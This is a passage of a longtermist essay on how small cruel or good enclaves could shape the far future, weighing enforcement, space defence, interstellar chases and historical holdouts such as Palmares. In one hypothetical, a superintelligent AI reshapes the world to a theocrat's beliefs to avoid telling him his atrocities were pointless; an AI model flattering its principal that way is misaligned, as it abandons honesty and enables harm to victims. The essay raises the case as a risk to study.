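Deliberate cruelty could also do far more harm with the same resources. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish minds created as tools, which may suffer while they work, from minds designed to suffer as much as possible. Minds designed to suffer would probably suffer much more per unit of resources, because a tool's design has to serve another purpose.

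How many people would want such a thing? *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the conditions for inclusion. The researchers counted people who gave three worrying answers:

- They agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- They chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
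- They thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of participants gave all three answers, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics, so religious belief can't be the whole explanation. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism, though the correlation was modest (0.25).

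These results are weak evidence of what anyone would do, because the questions were abstract, the participants came from online panels, and many contradicted themselves. Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, and most people who did so would presumably recoil from running a torture chamber. The essay's writers know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, which most believers would regard as blasphemy. Still, the survey makes it harder to assume that nobody with power would ever want one.

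A cruel community may also be unable to reform itself. In the essay's example, a theocratic ruler in 2040 has overseen thousands of executions and then acquires a superintelligent AI that serves his deepest wishes. To correct him, the AI would have to tell him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. It might instead decide that he would prefer it to reshape the world to fit his beliefs. The cruelty might also continue after the community had run out of enemies. Its members might compete to prove their devotion by demanding harsher punishments and widening the definition of evil, as people did in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror.

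The main reason for doubt is that indifference already causes enormous suffering. According to the essay, fanatical movements were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, but that figure leaves out animals. Factory farming kills hundreds of billions of them a year, and hardly anyone involved is motivated by hatred of the animals.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that future agents are very unlikely to value exactly what we would condemn. Of the vast number of things an agent could want, most have nothing to do with suffering. They think indifferent agents are much more likely than malicious ones, and that many of the most discussed s-risks are side effects.

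An enclave could cause great suffering on purpose or by accident. If the accidental kind is 20 times as likely, the deliberate kind is the larger danger only if it does more than 20 times as much harm. Nobody knows how the two compare in either likelihood or harm. It seems reasonable to worry most about sadists and fanatics in the very long run, but screening only for hatred would miss an enclave that treated billions of minds the way people now treat hens.

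### How much a small enclave could spoil

Suppose that a decent civilisation gets one unit of good from each unit of resources. An enclave holds a share s of all resources and does h units of harm with each unit it has. The total value is then

(1 − s) − sh,

which is zero when h = (1 − s)/s. An enclave with 1% of resources therefore cancels everything good elsewhere once it does 99 times as much harm per unit as the rest does good.

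The threshold is lower if the rest of civilisation does worse. The last column uses the low end of MacAskill's 5–10% estimate for a future without catastrophe and measures harm against the most good that anyone could do with the same resources.

| Enclave's share | Harm per unit that cancels all the good elsewhere | The same, if the rest achieves 5% of its potential |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 0.5 |
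| 1% | 99 | about 5 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 50 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 500 |
| One star system in 10²² | about 10²² | about 5 × 10²⁰ |

A figure like 99 may be too high. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that artificial minds, which evolution has not shaped, might be equally capable of happiness and suffering. If so, a civilisation devoted to happiness would produce about as much good from each unit of resources as the enclave produced harm, and a 1% enclave would reduce the total only from 1 to 0.98.

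But few societies would be that single-minded about happiness. They would spend most of their resources on comfort, art, status and other things people want, while the enclave might spend nearly all of its own on pain. If the best uses of resources are over a thousand times as good as ordinary ones, and the worst uses are just as extreme, 1% of resources controlled by sadists would outweigh 99% controlled by ordinary decent people. Many people also think that suffering matters more the worse it gets, which would raise the enclave's h further.

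The bottom row is a problem for anyone who simply adds up good and bad, because a single star system full of torture would barely affect the total for a flourishing universe. Someone who accepts this has little reason to sacrifice much to prevent one small hell. But anyone who thinks no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for that hell has to prevent every one, even in the most distant and best-defended places, which would take far more control over everybody else.

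### A rule that protects every holdout

People who want good strongholds to survive might propose a rule against conquering any community that has stayed independent. The rule would also protect cruel communities, so its value depends on what kinds of communities are likely to stay independent.

Suppose the order outside is indifferent and produces nothing of value, and absorbs any holdout that the rule doesn't protect. A good holdout is worth 1, a bad one of the same size is worth −r, and p is the chance that a holdout is good. On average, the rule then gains

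p − (1 − p)r,

which is positive only if p is greater than r/(1 + r).

If the outside order has some value of its own, absorption is less of a loss, so p has to be higher. The last column shows the case where the order would get half as much good from the territory as a good holdout would.

| Harm a bad holdout does, compared with the good a good one does (r) | How likely a holdout must be to be good | The same, if the outside order is half as good |
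|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% |
| 99 | 99% | 99.5% |

If the outside power were as cruel as the worst holdout, the rule would be worth having however small the chance that a holdout was good, because absorbing a holdout could never improve it. The rule is therefore most valuable under a tyrant and least valuable under a decent government. But a tyrant is also the ruler least likely to obey it, so in practice the rule might restrain only governments that had good reasons to intervene.

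The table may make the rule look worse than it is, because it leaves out holdouts that are neither good nor bad. Saving a worthless holdout from a worthless order changes nothing, so the rule does more good than harm if good holdouts outnumber bad ones by more than r to 1. If 100 out of 1,000 holdouts were good, one was terrible and the rest were neutral, the rule would just pass this test at r = 99. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that few agents will want the opposite of what is good therefore supports the rule, even if good communities are rare too.

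But the rule would also affect who sets up a holdout, because a place where nobody may interfere is most attractive to people who would otherwise face interference. If two more cruel groups joined those thousand holdouts, the rule would go from a gain of 1 to a loss of 197. An unconditional guarantee therefore seems unwise.

### Bans, permits, exits and rescue

Those conditions could be a few prohibitions that apply everywhere. Communities could live almost any way they liked as long as they didn't practise torture or slavery, or create minds in order to make them suffer. Indifferent rulers would lose little by accepting these prohibitions. Some people would go further and give every artificial world a "suffering floor", a limit below which nobody's experience could fall.

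The wording would be difficult because people disagree about what counts as slavery for a digital mind, and nobody knows for certain which digital minds can suffer. Checking would also be difficult, because a building that holds a million tortured minds might look like any other data centre. And a list can cover only the wrongs that its writers recognise, so one written today might well leave out farm animals.

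Governments could instead decide who may settle space, and on what terms. They might require every expedition to take monitoring equipment, a constitution that forbids atrocities, and AI systems that would refuse to take part in them. This has to happen before the settlers leave because, if space favours defenders, a fleet sent to stop a distant community from torturing people might be unable to do so.

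Brauner and Grosse-Holz show why leaving such decisions to later generations, who will probably know more, fails in the cases that matter most. Much of the possible harm lies in futures where indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and those agents would be making the decisions. However, a constitution that settlers accept at launch may mean little to their descendants ten thousand years later, and whoever issues the permits could refuse them to good communities as well.

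A right to leave would depend less on outsiders' judgement, because residents could decide for themselves whether a place was unbearable. It is also fairly easy to check whether anyone is getting out. The most oppressive regimes in history have banned departure, so inspectors could treat a closed border as a warning before they knew what was happening inside.

Some victims could not use the right to leave, though. Animals and small children can't ask to leave, and a regime could create victims who wouldn't want to. In an example from the discussion of the online essay *The Elysium Proposal*, an AI designs a mind that believes it has a moral duty to exist. The mind enthusiastically consents to its creation, then suffers horribly because of its internal workings. It would pass any test based on consent or exit, so a right to leave can only supplement a ban on making such minds.

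If everything else fails, outsiders could try to rescue the victims by force, but the enclave might be too well defended or might threaten to destroy much of the rescuers' territory. Outsiders might also not care enough to intervene. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists many reasons why decent governments stay out of other countries' affairs, including respect for sovereignty, fear of looking intolerant or colonial, and the usefulness of a cruel ally against a common enemy. The United States entered the Second World War only after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and according to the essay, it probably would not have joined at all if the Axis powers had been more careful.

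Yet if the suffering would otherwise last for billions of years, a simple calculation could justify almost any war to stop it. The same calculation would appeal to fanatics, who also believe they are fighting an unlimited evil. The essay rejects the view that fanatics must lose all power whatever the consequences, because insisting on this would itself make war more likely.

Conditions on settlement seem the most useful of these measures, provided that they are few and include a short list of bans and a right to leave. They would apply while outsiders still have influence, and would not depend on anyone's willingness to fight an interstellar war.

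### Who would enforce the rules

A body that could inspect every settlement, stop any ship and defeat any enclave would be very close to a global agent. If cruel people took it over, no good community could hold out against it. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* gives another reason for concern, since the body might suppress a community for rejecting a terrible practice that everyone else considered normal.

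Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, describes a general conflict between fears of too much control and fears of too little. With too little control, someone might create minds that suffer, spread a technology that could destroy everyone, or outgrow every society that cares about anything besides growth. With too much, the result might be a tyranny, or a dull and incompetent monopoly that stops anyone from trying something better. He compares those in control to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

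Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, but he warns that people who call for control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) concerns the same conflict. As 80,000 Hours summarise it, the paper supposes that any new technology might have some chance of destroying the world. Avoiding disaster could then require preventive policing and global governance. Some readers took this as a proposal for a worldwide surveillance state. 80,000 Hours consider that a mistake, because the argument only describes what might be necessary if the supposition were true.

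The argument can be adapted to malevolent strongholds, but it is weaker there. If each of 1,000 independent settlements had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a permanent hell, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. But while one person with a world-destroying weapon can kill everyone, one cruel settlement ruins only its own territory unless it expands, and the other 999 might still be good. Only someone who thinks a single hell is intolerable would conclude that the world needs as much policing against cruel settlements as against world-destroying weapons.

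MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which policing does more harm than good. In the example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future with neither harm has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so the world should accept the 1% risk.

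The same numbers apply to the worst enclaves in this section. An enclave with 1% of resources and 99 times the usual effect per unit of resources reduces the value of the future from 1 to 0, just as extinction would. If Althaus's 1% were the chance of such an enclave, preventing it would be worth 0.01. A world government that prevented it but made everything else 5% worse would lose about 0.05, so it would again do more harm than good.

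The bargain gets much worse if the government might turn cruel. A cruel ruler of everything has 100 times the resources of a cruel ruler of 1%, and could do 100 times the damage. So the enforcer is worth creating only if it is over 100 times less likely to become malevolent than the enclave was to appear. With a 1% risk of the enclave, the enforcer's own risk would have to be below 0.01%, even if it did no other harm. Caplan's estimate of the risk of lasting totalitarianism in a world with a single country is far higher, at 25%. A totalitarian world government might be far less cruel than the enclave in the example, and might not last forever, but it would have to be several thousand times less harmful to justify the risk.

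A superintelligent AI might be a better enforcer than any government if its designers gave it the right goals, since it could follow a short list of rules without pursuing interests of its own. It would have great power and, if its designers succeeded, very little freedom in how to use it. Somebody would still decide what the words in its rules meant. Sotala and Gloor (2017) divide suffering risks into those that superintelligent AI might prevent and those that it might cause, and an AI enforcer could do either.

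Dividing the job among several independent powers would be safer. They could agree on the same few bans, inspect each other's expeditions and act separately against violators. They would sometimes fail, because each might wait for the others or protect a useful ally. If they stopped only half of all malevolent strongholds and never turned into a tyranny, the gain in the example would be 0.005. A single enforcer that stopped every stronghold would do better only if its risk of becoming a tyranny as cruel as the enclave were below 1 in 20,000.

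This only partly answers the objection. It gives a reason to prefer incomplete enforcement to a body nobody could resist, but incomplete enforcement may let some atrocity continue forever in a place outsiders could have reached. People who find that unacceptable will still want the single enforcer, and will have to explain how to keep it trustworthy for billions of years. 80,000 Hours recommend research on how states can deal with global risks without centralising power in ways a dictator could exploit. They also suggest asking which risks need a global response and which ones individual states could handle.

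Other measures would prevent malevolent strongholds without policing space. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* favours preventing coups that rely on AI, protecting advanced AI systems from theft, and training them not to become fanatical. These measures would also make a hostile global agent less likely, so people who disagree about strongholds can all support them.

Controls on advanced chips could keep fanatical regimes from getting powerful AI, but the essay notes that they are also part of one proposed strategy in which liberal democracies would try to keep a decisive lead over everyone else. Such a lead would be reassuring only as long as the leading countries remained liberal democracies.

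Defensive technology has a similar drawback. The technologist Vitalik Buterin wants people to speed up inventions that help defenders more than attackers, such as better encryption and cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours list this as a way to resist totalitarianism, but point out that a totalitarian state could use the same security tools to keep other countries from disrupting dangerous AI projects inside its borders. Encryption that protects dissidents from their rulers could also help conceal torture from inspectors.

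## Whether a small holdout could survive beside a stronger power

Much of the disagreement about strongholds is over whether a small territory could hold out against a much larger power, a factual question that nobody can yet answer.

A small holdout on Earth would have poor prospects, because a dominant institution could watch everyone and stop them from arming. Optimism about holdouts rests mostly on space, particularly the distances between stars.

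### How strong the defence has to be

Defence dominance is a matter of degree. Suppose a defender can hold off anyone who spends up to k times as much on the attack as the defender spends on defence. A community with a share s of all resources could then survive an all-out attack by everyone else only if

k ≥ (1 − s)/s.

A community with half of everything needs no advantage (k = 1), one with 10% needs a ninefold advantage, and one with 1% needs a 99-fold advantage.

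Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, has made one of the few estimates of k. Stone imagines a war between two stars that each have a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors that captures much of a star's light. Stone estimates that k would be about 5 in that war, but finds 20 plausible. A community would need about 17% of all resources to survive an all-out attack if k is 5, and about 5% if k is 20, so a stronghold with 1% would fall in either case.

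This is too pessimistic in one respect, because no ruler could use all its forces at once. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so help from the far side would take at least 100,000 years to arrive. Only forces close enough to arrive together count. But the ruler can attack one star at a time. If k is 5, six neighbouring stars could together overwhelm one, so a stronghold scattered through the ruler's territory would be much weaker than one that filled a remote region of its own.

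### Distance, warning time and fast weapons

Stone's reasons for favouring the defender mostly follow from distance. An attacker has to send everything across interstellar space, while the defender has a star's energy and plenty of raw material nearby. An attacker 100 light years away also sees the defender as it was a century ago, and any weapon takes at least another century to arrive, so the attack has to overcome two centuries of unseen preparations. The attacker then waits another century to learn whether the attack worked, and by then the defender may have rebuilt.

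A projectile travelling at 90% of light speed needs no warhead, because each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Light from the launch outruns the projectile, so a defender who saw a launch d light years away would have d/v − d years of warning, where v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed.

| Weapon | Energy per kilogram | Warning from 10 light years | Warning from 100 light years |
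|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile at 90% of light speed | 28 megatons | 13 months | 11 years |
| Projectile at 99% | 131 megatons | 37 days | 1 year |
| Projectile at 99.9% | 459 megatons | 4 days | 37 days |
| Laser beam | does not apply | none | none |

The attacker has to supply all this energy, and a projectile that hits a cloud of dust may lose it well short of the target. Stone suggests surrounding a star with debris and moving the collectors away from anything that gets through. The debris would always have to be in place, because a beam arrives without warning.

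Collectors could also change course at random, so that a beam aimed at their predicted position would miss. But a commenter on Carlsmith's talk about whether good values can compete pointed out that the most efficient large structures may be unable to move fast enough. Defenders might then have to use less efficient ones, so defence would take more resources than it seems to.

The same commenter still puts the chance of defence dominance at about 80%, meaning that whoever reaches some resources first can protect them with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to take them. This is a personal judgement, and it does not mean that a holdout with 1% of resources has an 80% chance of surviving. Most people would count a tenfold advantage for the defender as defence dominance, but it would not be enough against an attacker with 99 times the holdout's resources.

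The estimate also leaves out attackers who only want to destroy, and so don't have to land, hold territory or keep anything intact. Stone likewise counts an attack as successful only if the attacker takes the star and keeps it. In an earlier essay, mostly about weapons that destroy everything, Stone predicted that wars between stars would favour the attacker. Both predictions could be right, since a ruler might be able to destroy a star that it couldn't capture.

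### A chase between the stars

Settlers would need time to build any defences. Stone thinks that fights between spacecraft would strongly favour the attacker, and that settlers might need about 20 years at a new star to build even a simple Dyson swarm. Their survival could therefore depend on how long they had before anyone followed them.

Suppose a holdout leaves at 0.8 of light speed, and a pursuer follows ten years later at 0.9. After t years of travel, the holdout has covered 0.8t light years and the pursuer 0.9(t − 10). These distances are equal when t is 90, so the pursuer catches up 72 light years out. Each extra year of head start moves that point 7.2 light years further away.

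A holdout that stops sooner arrives first, but its lead shrinks by about seven weeks for every light year it travels.

| Distance to destination | Holdout arrives after | Pursuer arrives after | Holdout's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years (nearest star) | 5.3 years | 14.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20 light years | 25 years | 32.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 40 light years | 50 years | 54.4 years | 4.4 years |
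| 72 light years | 90 years | 90 years | none |
| 100 light years | 125 years | 121.1 years | minus 3.9 years |

If the settlers need 20 years to fortify a star, a ten-year head start is not enough at any distance. They would need a head start of about 23 years for a star 20 light years away and 30 years for one 72 light years away. To reach the Andromeda galaxy 20 years before the same pursuer, they would have to leave about 350,000 years earlier.

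So the slower side should stop nearby, but a nearby star is also the easiest one for the ruler to attack again later with larger forces. A holdout with the fastest possible ships can do better by travelling farther, because a pursuer can gain on it only slowly. If the holdout travels at 0.99 of light speed and the pursuer at 0.999, a ten-year head start lasts for about 1,100 light years. If both travel at the same speed, the pursuer never catches up.

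The ships also have to slow down. A giant laser near the Sun could push a light craft to high speed and help it brake at its destination, but if the ruler seized the laser, the craft would fly past. Carrying fuel for braking avoids this danger but makes the ship heavier and slower, and carrying people makes it slower still.

The ruler might not have to chase a fleeing holdout. *Relativistic Colonization*, an online essay about a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, reports the paper's argument that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. A ruler who did this could have machines waiting wherever the holdout arrived. The holdout could send its own probes just as widely, but it would keep only the places it reached and fortified first.

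All this assumes that the holdout gets away. Stone thinks control of the long-term future has about a 70% chance of being settled on Earth and a 30% chance of being settled elsewhere in the solar system, with almost no chance of being settled between the stars. Within the solar system, a short lead could be decisive because solar collectors would power the factories that make more collectors. In Stone's example, one company spends $500 million to start a Dyson swarm, and a rival that starts four years later has to spend $40 billion to catch up. The winner could then stop anyone else from leaving.

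### Whether good values are a handicap

Even a well-defended community could lose its place over time if good values made it less competitive. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses the idea that they need not, roughly because people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and differ only in how they use it afterwards. Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both would gather resources in the same way and behave differently only once they had them.

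If the strategy-stealing assumption is true, a community with 1% of all resources might hope to keep about 1%. But the assumption is about differences in values, and a holdout's main problem is its size. If the ruler's strategy is to send 99 fleets against one, the community can't copy it. Strategy stealing helps only if the defences could defeat such an attack or the ruler doesn't want to attack.

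Carl Shulman made the argument in 2012, in the earliest version Assadi knows of (*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*). Shulman imagines two civilisations spreading from neighbouring stars. The Eudaimonians want to create happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand nearly as fast if they put off creating happy lives until they have claimed their territory. Their probes need only a few extra instructions for what to do at the end. If carrying these slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be less than four days behind the Locusts after ten billion light years.

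The small penalty never grows large because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. If there were always new stars to reach, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. Hanson agreed that the plan could work, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to build self-control into a probe than to find a person with that much patience.

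Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false, mainly because of locusts. On arriving in a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would refuse to do that. Two ordinary rivals could agree to stop wasting resources, since both would gain, but locusts would not agree because they want rapid growth.

The disagreement depends largely on how much faster the burning would make the locusts. A 1% advantage over ten billion light years would put them 100 million light years ahead, far enough to claim a great many galaxies. But near the speed of light, small gains in speed take a lot of energy. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes three and a half times as much energy and makes a ship only 0.9% faster, with almost no further gain possible. So locusts have little advantage if ordinary settlers can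 already travel that fast, but burning whole galaxies might help them a great deal if dust or braking keeps everyone much slower.

Good values could also be a disadvantage against less extreme rivals. People who refuse to lie or steal can copy fewer of their rivals' strategies. The most effective way to expand might involve exploitation or suffering. A rival might also save effort by not caring whether its descendants share its values. People who stop to reflect before launching might lose to people who don't. Carlsmith admits that the assumption is easier to refute when one can choose the worst imaginable rival, and nobody knows whether locusts would ever arise.

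The most serious of these weaknesses for a small stronghold may be its people. Machines can copy themselves across many stars and accept heavy losses, but a community that exists to protect human beings has to keep them alive through every attack. Stone notes that an attacker could spray radiation over large areas and give everyone cancer, which would not stop an AI from running the defences. Founders who considered digital minds worth protecting could build a safer stronghold by populating it with them instead.

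### What a race would leave behind

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models what happens if colonists spread for long enough without anyone coordinating them. Each colony grows at a star, or "oasis", and then launches seeds, most of which die on the way to other stars. If a colony has R resources to spend on seeds, each seed costs C, and one seed in A survives the trip, the average number of surviving seeds is

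G = R/(C × A).

If a colony has a million units, uses 1,000 of them to make each seed, and one seed in 1,000 survives, G is 1. Hanson shows that G has to be 1 at the very front of the expansion. If it were higher, some colonies could launch earlier or fly further and still replace themselves, and their descendants would take over the front. Competition therefore lowers G to 1, which means that on average only one seed from each star survives to settle another.

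Such a race could still leave room for a slow holdout, which might live around stars that the racers had passed over. Hanson finds an upper limit to the fraction of stars that colonists would ever occupy, and suggests that the race could leave vast unused resources behind. In a mailing-list exchange from the same year, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Wei Dai asked whether regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long.

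The model assumes, though, that the first seed to reach a star keeps it, and it ignores differences in the resources needed for defence, so it isn't evidence that a holdout could defend itself. It also needs many generations for competition to weed out everyone who isn't racing. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts the many short hops in Hanson's model with its own model of long-range settlement, which has few generations and so gives selection less time to work.

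Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour in such a race will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A global agent could coordinate 99% of civilisation, so it might have no reason to race except against the holdout. Locusts are therefore a greater danger if civilisation is divided than if one agent controls most of it.

Assadi asks how people could avoid a future shaped by competition that almost nobody would have chosen. Any of three conditions could prevent it: a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for each group to ignore its competitors. If someone gave these a 50%, 50% and 80% chance, each assuming the previous ones had failed, the chance of having none of them would be 5%. For a stronghold, it matters which condition is met, because the world government may be the enemy and strong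 defences the only protection left.

Assadi finds it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. But in tens of billions of years, cosmic expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, so a holdout in another group would be permanently out of reach if it survived until then. A holdout elsewhere in the Milky Way would still be reachable, because gravity holds the galaxy together.

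### Whether distant societies would fight at all

Phil Torres argued in a 2018 paper that settling space would probably lead to catastrophic wars. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about the paper, the argument starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that people without a common government fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Torres argues that space colonies would be too far apart to share a government. They might evolve into different species that barely understood each other, and their weapons would be powerful enough to make deterrence unreliable. Torres concludes that the longer people delay colonising space, the better.

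The post draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same distances. It argues that colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and that few people would care what their neighbours 200 light years away were doing. This seems right for two communities that want to be left alone, but it is less reassuring if one side is a ruler trying to control everything.

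*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply to Torres, calls interstellar warfare an oxymoron. It argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. If they were about to lose, they could destroy everything worth stealing except the star itself. The paper also argues that plunder makes little sense while empty stars remain, and that billions of stars would be undefended even if people had settled 99% of the galaxy.

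The reply makes an exception for a huge technological imbalance, which it calls highly unlikely between two human factions. But a holdout might face one, because a ruler with 99% of the resources could do far more research. The argument about plunder also doesn't cover wars to spread an ideology. The reply argues that these would be rare, partly because a transmission can carry ideas with fewer resources than a fleet. A stronghold would therefore have to defend itself against persuasive messages and hostile software as well as projectiles.

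Distances within the solar system offer much less protection. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on their positions. In *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling even the solar system could lead to wars, deliberate asteroid strikes on Earth and the extinction of ordinary humans. He also thinks military threats from space settlements could push Earth towards a totalitarian world government. If he is right, founding a stronghold on Mars might help create the kind of power it was meant to escape.

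The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* disputes most of this. It argues that asteroids would be poor weapons because they follow predictable orbits, an attacker might have to start moving one decades in advance, and an orbiting settlement could move out of the way. It also questions whether outside threats cause totalitarianism, since the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany were not significantly more threatened than Britain or France. Finally, it argues that the fragility of space settlements would make their inhabitants careful about provoking anyone.

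These points do more to answer Deudney's fears for Earth than to reassure a small settlement. According to the article, asteroids are inferior weapons mainly because nuclear weapons are smaller, easier to aim and easier to hide, but a ruler of Earth would presumably have plenty of nuclear weapons. Fragility makes people careful only if someone else can hurt them, and it mostly encourages a holdout facing a stronger power to surrender.

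### Weapons that could destroy a galaxy

Distance would not protect anyone from a disaster that spreads by itself. Stone lists several that could end a civilisation spanning a whole galaxy. Self-replicating machines could travel from star to star and destroy any life they found. *Strange matter*, a hypothetical, very stable form of matter, might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. The most extreme is *vacuum decay*, in which a disturbance tips empty space into a more stable state. A bubble with different laws of physics would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

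Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible and strange matter 20%. Stone considers self-replicating machines certainly possible and gives them a 75% chance of being able to destroy a galactic civilisation. If each of a billion star systems had a one in a million chance of starting such a disaster, we should expect about a thousand to start one, and the chance that none would is practically zero. Stone concludes that settling the galaxy without extremely effective governance would probably end in catastrophe.

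The calculation is correct if the one-in-a-million estimate is correct. But if physics doesn't allow a disaster, its probability is zero however many people try to cause it, so the argument shows that catastrophe is nearly inevitable only if at least one such weapon is physically possible and nobody can stop it. Stone is about 60% confident that the danger is real and inevitable under some patterns of settlement, and reports that others in the effective altruism movement give it around a 25% chance of being a real problem.

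The reply to Torres is more sceptical. It calls the idea of an unstable vacuum pure speculation, and calculates that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. Doing so would also take at least ten million years. That seems a good argument against a single weapon that blows up galaxies, but self-replicating machines could kill everyone while leaving the stars in place, and they could gather energy as they went.

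The commenter who gives defence dominance an 80% chance treats vacuum decay separately and thinks it about 40% likely that somebody could cause it. If the two questions are independent, these estimates imply a 48% chance both that territory is easier to defend than to attack and that nobody can destroy it with vacuum decay.

A small holdout that could cause vacuum decay would have a powerful deterrent against any ruler who wanted to live. But like other deterrents, it would give even a benevolent ruler a reason to attack before the weapon was ready. Stone thinks that preventing such disasters would require an essentially godlike system that travels ahead of settlers, sees any dangerous activity and can stop anyone.

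### What would change the estimate

Physicists may eventually find out whether vacuum decay is possible as they learn how particles behave at very high energies. If it isn't, one of the strongest reasons for policing every community would disappear. But if a small group could trigger it, a holdout's chances would depend more on whether others trusted it than on its defences.

The highest practical speed for a spacecraft matters almost as much. If dust and the need to brake limit ships to a speed that early ones can reach, a holdout keeps its head start indefinitely, but if ships keep improving for centuries, whoever leaves first is likely to be overtaken. Better maps of the dust between stars would help settle this, as would tests of ways to stop a fast ship without help from home.

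A laser's range depends partly on how large a mirror anyone can build. In principle, a perfect mirror 1,000 kilometres wide could focus one-micrometre infrared light onto a spot about 230 kilometres across ten light years away. The no-warning attack is much less of a threat if nobody can build such mirrors or keep them accurate enough. If they are easy to build, the danger depends on whether a Dyson swarm can dodge or withstand the beam without losing much of its output.

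Engineers could learn most, and soonest, about how quickly a new settlement can build its defences. With the speeds in the earlier chase and a ten-year head start, settlers who needed 20 years to build them could not finish before the pursuer arrived, wherever they went. If self-replicating factories cut that time to one year, the settlers could fortify any suitable star within about 65 light years. Asteroid mines and factories in the solar system would show which figure is closer long before anyone had to rely on it.

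## What history shows about holdouts, good and bad

In *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, Edward Gibbon argued that a modern tyrant's enemies could flee abroad, while a Roman emperor's enemies had nowhere to go. Gibbon was writing in the 1770s, when Europe was divided into many independent states. Someone who had offended one ruler could cross a border and find safety, a new career, freedom to complain and perhaps a means of revenge. Beyond the Roman frontier were only oceans, deserts, hostile tribes and dependent kings who would gladly hand over a fugitive to win the emperor's protection. For the emperor's enemies, Gibbon wrote, the world became "a safe and dreary prison". He thought that neighbouring states also restrained a modern tyrant at home, through their example, their criticism and the threat they posed, much as Caplan later argued about totalitarian regimes.

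Gibbon exaggerated how much Rome controlled, since the Parthian Empire lay just beyond its eastern frontier. One of his footnotes describes a Roman knight who tried to flee to Parthia under the emperor Tiberius and got no further than the straits of Sicily. Tiberius did not bother to punish him because his example posed so little danger. So a ruler can make escape nearly hopeless without controlling everything, as long as the places outside are hard to reach or unwelcoming.

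Gibbon thought people could be happy under a world empire. He considered the years from 96 to 180, when a series of able emperors ruled Rome with absolute power, the happiest period in human history. But that happiness depended on the emperor's character, and it ended when Marcus Aurelius left the throne to his son Commodus.

Immanuel Kant objected to world empire even under a good ruler. In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. A universal monarchy would therefore become a "soulless despotism", which would stifle the seeds of the good and then collapse into anarchy. Kant preferred many separate states, although he thought they would be in a state of war unless they formed a federation.

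If Kant was right, a stronghold would only have to outlast the global power, and it would be especially valuable afterwards because goodness would have died out elsewhere. But he predicted collapse because he thought law weakens over great distances. That was broadly true of governments that sent orders by horse and ship, but it may not apply to one with fast communications and loyal officials everywhere.

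### Palmares

People who had escaped slavery on the sugar plantations of Pernambuco, in north-eastern Brazil, gathered in the hills around the Serra da Barriga from about 1605. Their settlements, known together as Palmares, lasted until 1694. Around 11,000 people may have lived there in 1690, and some estimates for earlier decades are much higher.

Forest, steep ground and wooden fortifications protected the people of Palmares, and so did their enemies' other wars. The Dutch West India Company seized much of Pernambuco from the Portuguese in 1630 and held it until 1654, and the fighting made it easier for people to escape. After the Portuguese regained control, they attacked Palmares repeatedly, in some periods almost every year. They had a strong reason to persist, because a free settlement nearby encouraged enslaved people to run away.

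In 1678 the ruler of Palmares, Ganga Zumba, accepted a treaty. The Portuguese would recognise the freedom of people born in Palmares and give them land in the Cucaú valley. In return, he would hand over those who had recently escaped slavery. Many of his people refused, including his nephew Zumbi, who became the new leader. Ganga Zumba died that year, and the Portuguese soon re-enslaved many of those who had moved to the valley. In 1694 an army led by *bandeirantes*, frontier fighters from the south, brought artillery and destroyed the last major fortress. The Portuguese killed Zumbi the next year.

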